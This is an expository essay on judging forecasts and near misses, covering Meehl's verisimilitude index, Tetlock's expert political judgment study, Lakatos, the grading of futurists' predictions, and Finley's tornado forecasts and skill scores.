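Removing an error does not help either, because it also removes a true consequence. Suppose the theory is that there are nine planets and that Saturn has no rings. If we drop the mistake about Saturn, we also lose the consequence "if there are nine planets, then Saturn has no rings." That consequence is true, because there are eight planets and logicians count an if-statement as true when its first part is false.

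Comparing theories only by their true consequences, as Popper was tempted to do, would make "there are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" closer to the truth than "there are nine planets," because everything that follows from the shorter theory also follows from the longer one. One could then improve any false theory by adding any claim to it. Philosophers have since tried many other definitions of closeness to the truth. Some count only selected consequences, and others measure how much the world a theory describes resembles the real one. Lakens (2017) reports that no formal measure is widely accepted.

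Meehl could use a rougher idea of closeness to the truth because he wanted to answer a practical question, whether a theory had enough truth in it to be worth repairing. In *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (1990), he describes reading a fair and thorough review of the evidence on a friend's theory and being unable to tell whether the evidence refuted the theory, supported it or did something in between. A newspaper report of a car accident can get a driver's middle name wrong and still be good. A report that also gets the surname and the street wrong is poor but still contains some truth. We can make these judgments without a definition that covers every possible report.

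Meehl tried to measure verisimilitude by listing ten ways in which a theory can be right or wrong. They include whether it includes the right kinds of things, correctly specifies which of them rise and fall together, and gets the shape of the relationship right. He doubted that the ten reflected any single real quantity. He compared combining them to combining the prices of apples and oranges in a consumer price index, which is useful even if economists cannot say exactly what it measures. He suspected that how much each kind of error matters depends on what we most want to know.

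A high C is evidence of verisimilitude, but a theory with a high C can still be far from the truth. Ptolemy's astronomy put the Earth at the centre of the planets' orbits, yet it usually predicted their positions in the sky to within a few degrees. If the plausible range is the full 360 degrees, a prediction of an exact position that misses by three degrees scores 0.99. Such a record would be a good reason to trust Ptolemy's next prediction of where Mars will appear, but it would give little support to his claim that Mars orbits the Earth.

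The index also needs a numerical scale, so it can score errors of amount or date but not a prediction that named the wrong event of the right kind. Lakens mentions that Meehl considered a simpler "box score", which counts the features a theory predicted correctly, but admitted it was too simple. For example, Kokotajlo's forecast of AI agents was right about their arrival and the date but wrong about their training, so it scores two out of three. But listing the details of the training separately would lower his score, and listing the agents' abilities separately would raise it.

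### Who sets the plausible range

Even with a numerical scale, the score depends heavily on S, the plausible range. If everyone already expected the result in the worked example to be positive, the range would run only from 0 to 1. Theory A's score would drop from 0.855 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Theory B's would drop from 0.5 to 0, because "above 0" would no longer rule anything out. If we considered anything from −10 to 10 plausible, theory A would score 0.985 with the same prediction and the same result.

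The score for a missed date also depends on the range of dates that seemed plausible beforehand. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast about Diplomacy missed by three years. If we treat it as an exact prediction, it scores 0.94 when the plausible range is 50 years wide and 0.7 when it is 10 years wide. An admirer of the forecast might honestly remember that in 2021 nobody had any idea when machines would learn to negotiate, while a critic might remember that the milestone seemed close. Dated forecasts by other people would be better evidence of the plausible range than either memory.

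The score also depends on the choice of units, especially for quantities that grow many times over. Say a forecaster predicts that a product will have 10 million users, and it ends up with a billion. If the plausible range runs from zero to 8 billion people, the error is about an eighth of the range and the forecast scores 0.88. Measured in powers of ten, starting from a million users, the range is 3.9 wide, the error is 2, and the score is 0.49. Powers of ten seem fairer here because the forecast was wrong by a factor of 100, but the formula doesn't require them.

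Meehl knew that people would have to agree on S, and he wanted each field to adopt conventions for it based on background knowledge. He called his indexes crude but did not consider their flaws decisive objections. He thought researchers should test an index as they would a scientific theory. They could take many small, old disputes, such as rival proposals about the molecular structure of benzene, and check whether an index computed from the evidence agreed with the verdict scientists eventually reached.

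One way to avoid arguments about S is to leave it out. *Predicted as observed?* (2022) reports that several critics had found Meehl's index too complex, and proposes dividing the size of the predicted effect by the size of the observed one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. A theory that predicted an effect of 0.2 when the observed effect was 0.4 would get 0.5. This ratio is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure how risky the prediction was. The theory would get 0.5 whether people had expected anything from −1 to 1 or had been almost certain the effect would be between 0.2 and 0.5.

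### Precision earns more than accuracy

The index also has a bias that would remain even if everyone agreed on S. Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, tested the index by computer simulation. She knew the true values in the simulation, so she could vary the precision and accuracy of a theory's predictions separately. She also varied the sample size and the reliability of the measurements, and added an outside influence that the simulated researchers did not control.

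In Hogarty's results, less reliable measurements lowered C, as one would hope. Larger samples made C less erratic but hardly changed its average, which is an advantage over the significance tests Meehl had criticised. The uncontrolled influence was more troublesome, because it biased C in a direction she could not predict.

But she also found that the precision of a prediction affected C far more than its accuracy did. In *Risky Predictions, Damn Strange Coincidences, and Theory Appraisal*, a dissertation on the same index, Hogarty again found that intolerance, or precision, had the strongest influence on the average score. Verisimilitude did not have a strong influence, which is a serious problem for an index meant to identify theories that are close to the truth.

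The formula explains much of this. If a theory's predictions are always correct, narrowing them from half the plausible range to a single point doubles its score from 0.5 to 1. A theory that always predicts a single point scores 0.75 even if its errors average a quarter of the plausible range, which is a lot, so perfect accuracy would raise its score by only a third.

Forecasters can also raise C by claiming more precision than they have. Replacing an interval with its midpoint gives a higher C unless the original interval misses by half the plausible range or more. If theory A's supporters had predicted exactly 0.2, they would have missed by 0.2 and scored 0.9 instead of 0.855. If theory B's supporters had replaced their range of 0 to 1 with its midpoint, 0.5, they would have missed by 0.1 and scored 0.95. Without any new knowledge, they would have moved from well below theory A's original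 0.855 to well above it.

This matters less for scientific theories than for forecasters. Meehl assumed that the interval follows from the theory, so theory B's supporters would have no right to predict 0.5, but a forecaster chooses how wide an interval to give. If forecasters knew they would be scored by C, their best strategy would usually be to name a single number and hide their uncertainty. The Brier score doesn't have this problem, because forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

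### How well a guesser would do

The index gives a lot of credit to false precision, and it also gives a lot to guesses made with no knowledge. Suppose a guesser picks a point at random in the plausible range, and the result is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The guesses miss by S/2 on average when the result is at one end of the range, and by S/4 when it is in the middle. Averaged over all possible results, the miss is S/3. A point has no width, so the guesser's average score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

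Theory B made a correct prediction and scored 0.5. A random guess scores higher than that three times out of four.

Someone who always guesses the middle of the range does even better. The guess can never miss by more than half the range, so it never scores below 0.5, and it averages 0.75. In the worked example, the middle is 0. If the quantity were a correlation, which measures how closely two things go together, guessing 0 would mean predicting no correlation. The result was 0.4, so the guess scores 0.8, only slightly less than theory A.

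Meehl's normalised version of the index solves only part of the problem. He based it on the best and worst cases, and *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* explains that it gives a weak theory 0 and a strong theory 1. If a weak theory is one that correctly predicts only a direction, doubling C and subtracting 1 produces this scale. Theory B then scores 0, which is fair because its success was not very impressive. But the random guesser now averages 0.33, which looks like a third of the way to a perfect theory.

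We might instead set the zero at 0.25, the worst score a directional theory can get, which occurs when the result lies at the far end of the wrong side. Theory B would then score 0.33 and the random guesser 0.56. Rescaling of this kind changes the scores but not their order, so the guesser always stays ahead of theory B.

Setting the zero at the random guesser's average of 0.67 would also be unfair, because Theory B would get a negative score for being right. It deserves a little credit because its prediction carried a small risk, since it would have failed if the result had been below 0.

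We can compare each prediction more fairly with random guesses of the same kind. For theory A, we can place intervals 0.2 wide at random in the plausible range and count how many come at least as close to 0.4 as theory A's did. For theory B, we can toss a coin to choose between "above 0" and "below 0." For the prediction of exactly 0, we can pick points at random.

| Prediction, when the result is 0.4 | C | 2C − 1 | Guesses of the same kind that do as well |
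|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A: between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.855 | 0.71 | 22% |
| Middle of the range: exactly 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Theory B: above 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 50% |

These percentages give a better idea of the evidence than C does. If a good theory would always come at least this close, the Bayes factor in favour of theory A is 1/0.22, or about 4.5. It is 2.5 for the prediction of exactly 0, and 2 for theory B. Meehl was right that theory A's near miss deserves more credit than theory B's success. But one such near miss is only modest evidence, which is hard to tell from a score of 0.855.

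Near misses can still add up to strong evidence. If theory A came this close on five unrelated questions, a guesser would do as well on all five only about one time in 1,800. Theory A's average C would be 0.855, the same as after one test.

Comparing a forecaster with a random guesser is also too generous in most real cases, because people usually know that some outcomes are more likely than others. IQ tests, for example, have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so someone who predicts 100 for everyone will miss by about 12 points on average. With a plausible range of 90 points, this person gets an average score of about 0.87 without knowing anything about the people being tested. The theory that predicted an IQ between 111 and 114 for someone who scored 120 got 0.90. We would need to see how the theory scored on many people before concluding that it was better than always predicting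 100.

S gives the limits of what people thought possible, but not which outcomes they thought likely. A fair comparison needs a guesser who knows both. Meehl came close to this idea when he considered theories that predict the shape of a curve but not its exact values. Shapes have no obvious plausible range, since infinitely many curves are possible. He suggested surveying a field's published research to see how often each shape had appeared, and using that frequency to judge how risky the prediction was. In a field where most quantities have grown exponentially for years, a prediction of more exponential growth would therefore earn little credit unless it also got the rate right.

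## When "almost right" is an excuse

Meehl's index measures a near miss by the distance between the prediction and the result. When people defend a failed forecast as "almost right," they often mean instead that the predicted event nearly happened, and would have if some small thing had gone differently. This claim is much harder to check because it concerns events that never took place.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became interested in such claims in the 1980s, while watching political advisers explain away their wrong predictions about the Soviet Union. As he recalled in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (2007), liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent. When events went differently, both sides found reasons why they had not really been wrong. Tetlock used an old term, "outcome-irrelevant learning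 structure," for a situation like this, in which people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

### Almost right, but never almost wrong

In 1998 Tetlock published two studies of professional observers of world politics in an article subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right."

One study followed up experts who had made five-year forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa or Canada. Those whose forecasts had failed could defend them by saying that the predicted outcome had nearly happened, that it was still coming but later than expected, or that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much. Experts readily accepted that history had nearly gone the other way when this protected their forecasts. Those who did so most had scored high on a measure of the need for closure and simplicity, which roughly means that they liked definite answers and simple explanations.

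Some forecasters who claimed to have been almost right had evidence for it. Those who had predicted that Canada would break up could cite the referendum of October 1995, in which Quebec rejected sovereignty by 50.6 percent to 49.4. A switch by fewer than 30,000 voters would have reversed the result. In August 1991, hardliners briefly seized control in Moscow, so forecasters who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that it might have survived if the hardliners had planned better.

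In the other study, Tetlock asked experts about moments when history might have taken a different course, some of which fit poorly with the experts' own theories. Someone who believes nuclear deterrence kept the superpowers from fighting each other, for example, has a reason to deny that they ever came close to nuclear war. The experts tended to reject such close calls, and again the tendency was strongest among those with a high need for closure and simplicity.

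An individual expert could consistently believe that the events that supported her theory were inevitable and the ones that contradicted it were flukes, and she might be right. But whether Quebec nearly left Canada doesn't depend on who predicted that it would. If experts with opposing theories all find that history nearly went the other way exactly when it contradicted them, most of them must be judging how close an outcome was by whether it fits their theory.

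### Tetlock gives partial credit

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covered many more forecasts. Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes a typical question, in which the expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent.

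Tetlock sorted the experts by how they thought, using a distinction from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and apply it everywhere. "Foxes" know many small things, distrust grand theories and change their minds more easily. Foxes forecast better. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports scores on a scale where the average expert gets 0. Foxes got about 0.015 and hedgehogs about −0.025, which is worse than the −0.01 for random guessing.

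Tetlock tested the hedgehogs' many objections to this result by changing the scoring. One change gave partial credit for wrong forecasts that the forecaster claimed were near misses. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, this helped the hedgehogs catch up because they had more misses to excuse. But only implausibly large amounts of credit closed the gap.

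An invented example shows why the credit has to be so large. A hedgehog gives an event a 90 percent chance, a fox gives it 60 percent, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.36 (lower is better). If we accept the excuse that the event nearly happened and score the outcome as 0.5 instead of 0, the hedgehog's score improves to 0.16 and the fox's to 0.01, so the difference shrinks from 0.45 to 0.15. To make the two scores equal, we would have to score the outcome as 0.75, even though the event never happened.

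Tetlock also tried giving extra credit for being right with extreme confidence, adjusting for question difficulty, and allowing for disputes about what had happened. LeCompte reports that the foxes stayed ahead each time.

Two other findings suggest that the hedgehogs' pleas were mostly excuses. Collins notes that experts commonly asked not to have a near miss held against them, but almost none asked for the same leniency toward others who had predicted an event that didn't occur. Someone who sincerely believed an event had almost happened would have to say that everyone who predicted it was almost right, including rivals whose reasons he thinks are foolish.

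The experts also learned much more from their successes than from their failures. Tetlock used Bayes' theorem to calculate how much each outcome should have changed an expert's confidence, given what the expert had said beforehand. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs raised their confidence in their views by 80 percent of the prescribed amount. When their forecasts failed, they lowered it by only 19 percent of the prescribed amount, and some became more confident instead. Foxes, by contrast, made 60 percent of the prescribed change after successes and 59 percent after failures.

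This difference adds up quickly. Suppose an expert has one success that should raise her confidence in her theory by 20 percentage points and one failure that should lower it by 20. Together they should leave her confidence unchanged, and a typical fox's would be almost unchanged. A typical hedgehog would gain 16 points from the success and lose about 4 from the failure, ending about 12 points more confident even though the record gives no net support for her theory.

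Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a partial defence of the hedgehogs. While working in Tokyo as an economist for a Swiss bank, Tschoegl noticed that the fund managers he advised consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Hedgehogs help with this by arguing sincerely for unusual forecasts, even though they will be wrong much of the time. They would be no use if they drifted toward the consensus after each failure. This is a good reason to listen to hedgehogs, but not to believe any particular forecast they make.

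Conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy, are easy to excuse when they fail. The economist John Cochrane suggested that hedgehogs might do better on these than on the unconditional forecasts Tetlock had mostly collected. Dan Gardner and Tetlock doubted it, but admitted in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the idea was very hard to test. Governments rarely adopt exactly the policy the forecaster had in mind, so when the predicted result doesn't follow, the forecaster can always insist that the condition wasn't met, as experts in Tetlock's study had done.

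### When a theory deserves another chance

Scientists make similar excuses, and some of these excuses have led to important discoveries. The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to explain how those differ from the rest. He thought that scientists work within research programmes, each with a "hard core" of central claims that its members agree not to give up. Around the hard core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which a theory needs to yield a definite prediction. When a prediction fails, the scientists change something in the belt.

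By the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying slightly from the path Newton's laws predicted. They kept Newton's laws, which were the hard core, and gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. A random guess along the 360 degrees of the zodiac, where the planets move, would have come that close about one time in 180.

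Le Verrier then tried the same repair on Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed slightly with Newton's laws. He proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, even closer to the sun. Astronomers searched for decades but never found it. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet, so this time the fault was in the hard core.

The same excellent astronomer made both repairs, and both were the same kind of excuse. Nobody could have told from the reasoning alone that one was right and the other wrong, but each led to a prediction that others could check with a telescope. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its repairs lead to new predictions and some of them succeed, and degenerating if the repairs only explain away failures.

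Meehl adopted this strategy, which he called Lakatosian defence, but thought psychologists used it far too freely. In *Appraising and Amending Theories* he allows it only for a theory that has already earned credit by making risky predictions that succeeded or came close. The repair must also lead to new predictions that are confirmed.

Probability theory supports the requirement of earned credit. Suppose a prediction will succeed if a theory and an auxiliary assumption are both true, and fail otherwise. We give the theory a 90 percent chance of being true and the assumption, independently, 60 percent. If the prediction fails, they can't both be true, which rules out a possibility that had a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Of the remaining 0.46, the theory is true in 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so its probability is now 0.36/0.46, or about 78 percent. The assumption's probability has fallen to about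 13 percent, so it makes sense to keep the theory and blame the assumption.

If we had initially given the theory only a 50 percent chance, the same failure would lower its probability to about 29 percent and the assumption's to about 43 percent. Blaming the assumption would then be a mistake, although the theory's supporters could still blame it in the same words.

A forecaster with a good record deserves more patience after a failure than an unknown one does. But this reasoning can become circular if the record consists of near misses. If we count the first failure as a success because it was close, and then use that success to excuse the next failure, the forecaster can build a good reputation without ever being right. Only predictions that were right as stated, or near misses that a guesser would have been unlikely to achieve, can justify leniency.

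### Telling credit from excuses

Tetlock's results and Meehl's rule suggest four tests for a claim to have been almost right.

How much a near miss counts as evidence of skill depends on how close the forecast had to be and whether that tolerance was set beforehand. Suppose a forecaster predicts the year of some event, and any year in a particular decade seemed equally plausible. If the event happens near the middle of the decade, a random guess would be within one year of it about 20 percent of the time and within three years about 60 percent of the time. Even if a good forecaster always came that close, success would give a Bayes factor in favor of skill of 5 with the narrow tolerance and only about 1.7 with the wide one. If the grader chooses a tolerance after seeing the error, and makes it wide enough to include the error, every forecaster passes and the Bayes factor is 1.

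Many forecasters never state a tolerance, but a reader can choose one before looking up what happened, or ask someone who doesn't know the results to choose it. Tschoegl and Armstrong list the claim that a prediction "hasn't come about yet" among the hedgehogs' defences, and this defence sets no time limit. If an event happens three years late, the error can be measured, but until it happens the forecaster can use the same defence whether the event is merely late or will never happen.

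A fair grader also has to mark down near hits, predictions that came true but nearly didn't. Before the Quebec referendum, one expert gave Canada an 80 percent chance of breaking up, and another gave it 20 percent. Since Canada held together, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04. The first expert argues that the vote could have gone either way and that a Yes would have broken up the country. If we accept this, we should average his score over the two possible results, which gives 0.34. But the same reasoning applies to the other expert, whose average is also 0.34. If the outcome really was a coin toss, we can't use it to judge which of them was the better forecaster, so the first expert's prediction should count as neither a failure nor a success.

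Near hits are easy to overlook because people who were right rarely volunteer that they were lucky. A grader can look for them by asking the same questions about each success that she would have asked if it had failed, such as whether the wording was vague, whether the event happened just before the deadline, or whether it depended on one person's decision.

The explanation for a failed forecast should also predict something new, as Le Verrier's did. If the Moscow coup of 1991 failed only because of bad planning, then memoirs and archives should show that army commanders would have obeyed better-organised leaders. Someone who says this before the archives open risks being wrong. Kokotajlo's explanation for the missing flood of AI propaganda is that outsiders may be unable to see it. This would become testable if he said what a leak from a bot farm, or a better method of detection, should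 reveal. The explanation that politics is unpredictable leads to no new prediction, and it applies equally to the expert's next forecast. Collins observes this about experts who began the study confident and ended it sounding like radical sceptics about forecasting.

A forecaster who explains an error should correct for it next time. Suppose she predicted that three developments would take two, four and six years. All three happened, but they took three, six and nine years, 1.5 times as long as she predicted. Using the same method, she estimates that the next development will take four years. If she believes that only her timing was off, she should forecast six. If she forecasts four and later blames timing again, her explanation was only an excuse. A reader who notices the pattern can multiply her new forecast by 1.5, though three cases are weak evidence and the next development may be of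 a different kind.

This last test is the most useful for judging a new prediction, because it can turn a record of errors into a better forecast. It also takes the longest to apply, since it requires at least two rounds of predictions.

### How much depends on the grader

Even when a forecaster makes no excuses, graders must decide how to score predictions that were partly right, and their decisions can change the result as much as the predictions do. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 35 came true, 35 failed and 30 were near misses. The forecaster scores 35 percent if near misses count for nothing, 50 percent if they count for half and 65 percent if they count in full.

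A set of 100 technology forecasts from 1967 shows some of the difficulties. They come from *The Year 2000*, a famous book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, and include business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and human hibernation. In 2002 Richard Albright published the grades that a panel of eight experts had given them. As Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, the panel used a five-point scale:

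1. Bingo
2. Okay
3. Not Yet
4. Oops
5. What?

A forecast counted as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower. About 45 percent passed.

A grade of "Not Yet" amounts to an excuse of bad timing, and it earned no credit by itself. But it could still affect the result through the average. If seven judges said "Okay" and one said "Not Yet," the average was 2.125 and the forecast failed. If one of the seven said "Bingo" instead, the average was exactly 2 and the forecast passed.

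The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and least about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit. Muehlhauser concludes that the results are hard to assess, partly because nobody polled other experts about the same list in 1967.

He is more certain that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates, and he takes this to mean they expected about that many to come true. No reasonable leniency in scoring would bring the results that high. Even if each of the 55 or so failures earned half credit, the total would rise only to about 72 percent.

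In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how well thoughtful people had predicted the distant future. He believed that advanced AI might make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that such predictions have a terrible record. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he chose three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the predictions in their nonfiction. In about eight weeks, Arb searched 475 files, covering about a third of that nonfiction, and found hundreds of predictions.

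Arb graded each prediction for correctness from 0 to 2, with 1 for a near miss, and for difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction of something already generally known got a 1 for difficulty, expert consensus got a 2, and a speculative prediction that followed a trend got a 3. Predictions that went beyond the trend or were oddly detailed got a 4, and prescient ones with no trend to go on got a 5. Arb multiplied the two grades to get the prediction's score.

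Like Meehl's index, this scheme can reward a risky near miss more than a safe success. A near miss of difficulty 5 scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a correct statement of the expert consensus scores 2 × 2 = 4. A complete failure scores 0 whatever its difficulty. The grader's leniency therefore matters most for the boldest predictions, because changing a 0 to a 1 adds one point for an obvious prediction and five for a prescient one. Bold predictions about distant decades are also often the hardest to grade.

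Difficulty is also a matter of judgment, since the grader has to imagine how a prediction sounded half a century ago. Arb lowered the difficulty of one of Clarke's predictions to 3, which took it out of the hardest group, but Karnofsky thought it was more impressive than any still rated 4.

Asimov got about half of his predictions right, and Karnofsky was impressed because many were detailed and not at all obvious. Clarke did about as well, but Karnofsky found his correct predictions less impressive and his predictions often hard to interpret. Heinlein got about 35 percent right, and some of his successes were very easy, such as predicting that there would be no time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have found one, so a grader who counted only the first would have marked him correct. Karnofsky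 thought the three writers' combined record looked "fine."

The programmer and writer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion the same year. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one of them had a poor record. He put accuracy at 7 percent for the inventor Ray Kurzweil, 3 percent for the physicist Michio Kaku and 10 percent for the business speaker Patrick Dixon. Several others were too vague to score or had made predictions too far ahead to judge.

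The two men disagree less about accuracy than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly graded different people. They also seem to agree about what a good score is. One of the better forecasters Luu chose for contrast was the software engineer Steve Yegge, whose accuracy he put at 50 percent, about the same as Asimov's. Both men also allow for difficulty. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, but explained that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions.

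Kurzweil is the only forecaster both Karnofsky and Luu discuss, and they do seem to differ in how leniently they judge him. Karnofsky relied on other people's assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions and called the record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine," too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. He added that if this does turn out to be the most important century, Kurzweil will look prescient and only a little early. Karnofsky was excusing Kurzweil's timing, but he did say what would have to happen for the excuse to hold. Luu complained that Kurzweil rounded facts up in favour of his own predictions. Some of the gap between Karnofsky's "fine" and Luu's 7 percent may come from which predictions each assessment included, but a grader who accepts early dates and generous readings will always find a much better record than one who refuses them.

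Their main disagreement is about which past forecasters resemble the people now making predictions about AI. Karnofsky thought the science fiction writers had made almost no effort, and that if they could still get as many as half of their hard predictions right, people who survey experts, weigh objections and state their uncertainty should do better. He also thought that even a record like Heinlein's would leave the case for an important century worth taking seriously.

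Luu thought that good forecasters had differed from bad ones by knowing their subjects deeply and learning from their mistakes, not by putting in effort of this kind. The bad ones applied one or two big ideas to everything, then used a few predictions that had come true, or vaguely sounded as if they had, to sell the next ones. He judged that the AI forecasts Karnofsky relied on more closely resembled the failed futurists' work. Regrading Asimov more strictly would not settle the disagreement, because Luu could accept all of Arb's grades and still deny that Asimov's successes are much evidence about AI forecasts.

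## What a record shows when no rival forecast is compared

Most records of near misses show how often the forecaster came close, but not how often anyone else would have. Nobody in 1967 polled other experts about the predictions in *The Year 2000*, for example. In the 1880s, one meteorologist's tornado forecasts were right more than 96 percent of the time, but forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right more often.

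### Finley's tornadoes

In March 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, began forecasting twice a day whether each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States would have a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts the results for the first three months into a table:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
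| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent. Tornadoes are so rare that "no tornado" is usually right, and Finley had counted each correct "no tornado" the same as a correct warning.

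But the rule that beat Finley never warns anyone, and Finley gave 28 correct warnings. Gilbert looked for a measure that would take this into account. He first left out the easy cases. On 123 occasions Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both, and he was right on 28 of these, or 23 percent. Gilbert then asked how many of the 28 could have been luck. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so someone who issued 100 warnings at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8, to be right. Gilbert subtracted these from both numbers:

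(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) ≈ 0.216

A perfect forecaster would score 1, and someone who always says "no tornado" would score 0 because they give no correct warnings. Finley scored above 0, so he did know something about tornadoes, although his percentage of correct forecasts could not show it.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another measure later that year. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random guesser the rest, and calculated what share the infallible one must have made to produce Finley's results. That share is the proportion of tornadoes that Finley predicted minus the proportion of tornado-free occasions on which he gave a false alarm, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.523.

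Wladimir Köppen, who worked on the same problem in Germany, doubted that any single number could measure the value of a set of forecasts. He preferred to look at what happened after each kind of forecast. A tornado followed 28 percent of Finley's warnings but only 0.9 percent of his "no tornado" forecasts. Köppen also examined temperature forecasts for Hamburg in the summer of 1883. Warm weather followed 17 percent of the "warm" forecasts made a month ahead and 14 percent of the "cold" ones, so people could learn almost nothing from them. For daily forecasts, the figures were 77 percent and 0 percent.

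Finley's critics also argued about near misses, in which a tornado touched down just outside the district he had named. When G. E. Curtis checked Finley's forecasts for June 1885, Gilbert's simpler measure, which does not subtract lucky hits, came to 0.21. Counting adjacent districts raised it to 0.40. Hazen, in *Verification of Tornado Predictions*, gave partial credit based on how far away the tornado was and got 49 percent. But a guesser also does better when neighbouring districts count. Neither figure is adjusted for this, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from Finley's skill.

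### Skill scores and baselines

Meteorologists now use the word "skill" for a forecaster's improvement over a baseline forecast. The general formula for a skill score, which the online guide *Forecast verification* gives, is:

skill score = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who only matches the baseline scores 0. A negative score means the forecaster did worse than the baseline.

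The choice of baseline can change whether a forecaster appears skilled. If we score Finley by his number of correct forecasts and use "always say no tornado" as the baseline, his skill score is (2,708 − 2,752)/(2,803 − 2,752), or about −0.86. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, instead compares him with someone who issues the same number of warnings at random. By that comparison, Finley does 36 percent better than chance.

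A simple rule is usually a better comparison than random guessing. Common choices are no change from the latest observation, the long-run average, and a continuation of the recent trend. *Forecast verification* includes a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts that we can use to compare these rules. The trend rule needs two earlier days, which leaves eight to score. The forecaster's average error on those eight days was 2.5 degrees Celsius.

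| Baseline | Its average error | Forecaster's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Same temperature as the day before | 4.0° | 0.38 |
| Long-run average, taken as 14° | 4.6° | 0.46 |
| Continue the change between the last two days | 5.8° | 0.57 |

The forecaster beats all three simple methods, but someone who wanted to make her look good could choose the trend rule for comparison and report a score 50% higher than the no-change rule would give. *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* describes the generally accepted remedy, which is to compare the forecaster with the most accurate simple method. The article adds that a mixture of the average and the no-change forecast is more accurate than either. In this sample, predicting the midpoint between yesterday's temperature and 14 degrees gives an average error of 3.9 degrees, slightly smaller than the no-change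 rule's error.

For daily temperatures, the trend is a poor guide because a warm day after a cool one doesn't make the next day warmer still. For a quantity that has doubled every year for a decade, the trend may be very hard to beat, and almost anyone who predicts growth will seem very accurate compared with a forecast of no change. H. H. Clayton made a similar point about the weather in 1889. He thought everyone ought to know their local climate, so forecasts had value only when they were right more often than predictions based on well-known facts about that climate.

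Having many forecasts also helps. *Forecast verification* warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples, such as these eight days. On one of them the temperature fell by 8 degrees, which the no-change rule missed completely. Without that day, the forecaster's skill score against the rule would fall from 0.38 to 0.29.

The same formula works for probability forecasts. The two rain forecasters described earlier had Brier scores of 0.09 and 0.25, so the better one's skill score against the other is (0.09 − 0.25)/(0 − 0.25), or 0.64.

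The textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods* says that simple methods are sometimes the best available, but more often serve as benchmarks that a new method has to beat. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) likewise bases its whole evaluation procedure on testing a method against reasonable alternatives, and advises choosing the criteria in advance.

### Six forecasts within 25 percent

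Suppose a forecaster predicted six quantities and every prediction came within 25 percent of the result, but nobody recorded what other people expected. How impressed should we be?

We can calculate a Bayes factor if we are willing to guess how often different methods would come that close. Say a method with real insight would do it 70 percent of the time, a trend line 50 percent and a blind guesser 10 percent. If the six questions are independent, the chance of getting all six is:

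- 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent, with insight
- 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent, with a trend line
- 0.1⁶, or one in a million, with blind guessing

The Bayes factor is about 117,600 for insight over guessing and about 7.5 for insight over the trend line. Someone who began with even odds in each comparison would now be practically certain that the forecaster was not guessing, but would give insight a probability of 0.88 against the trend line.

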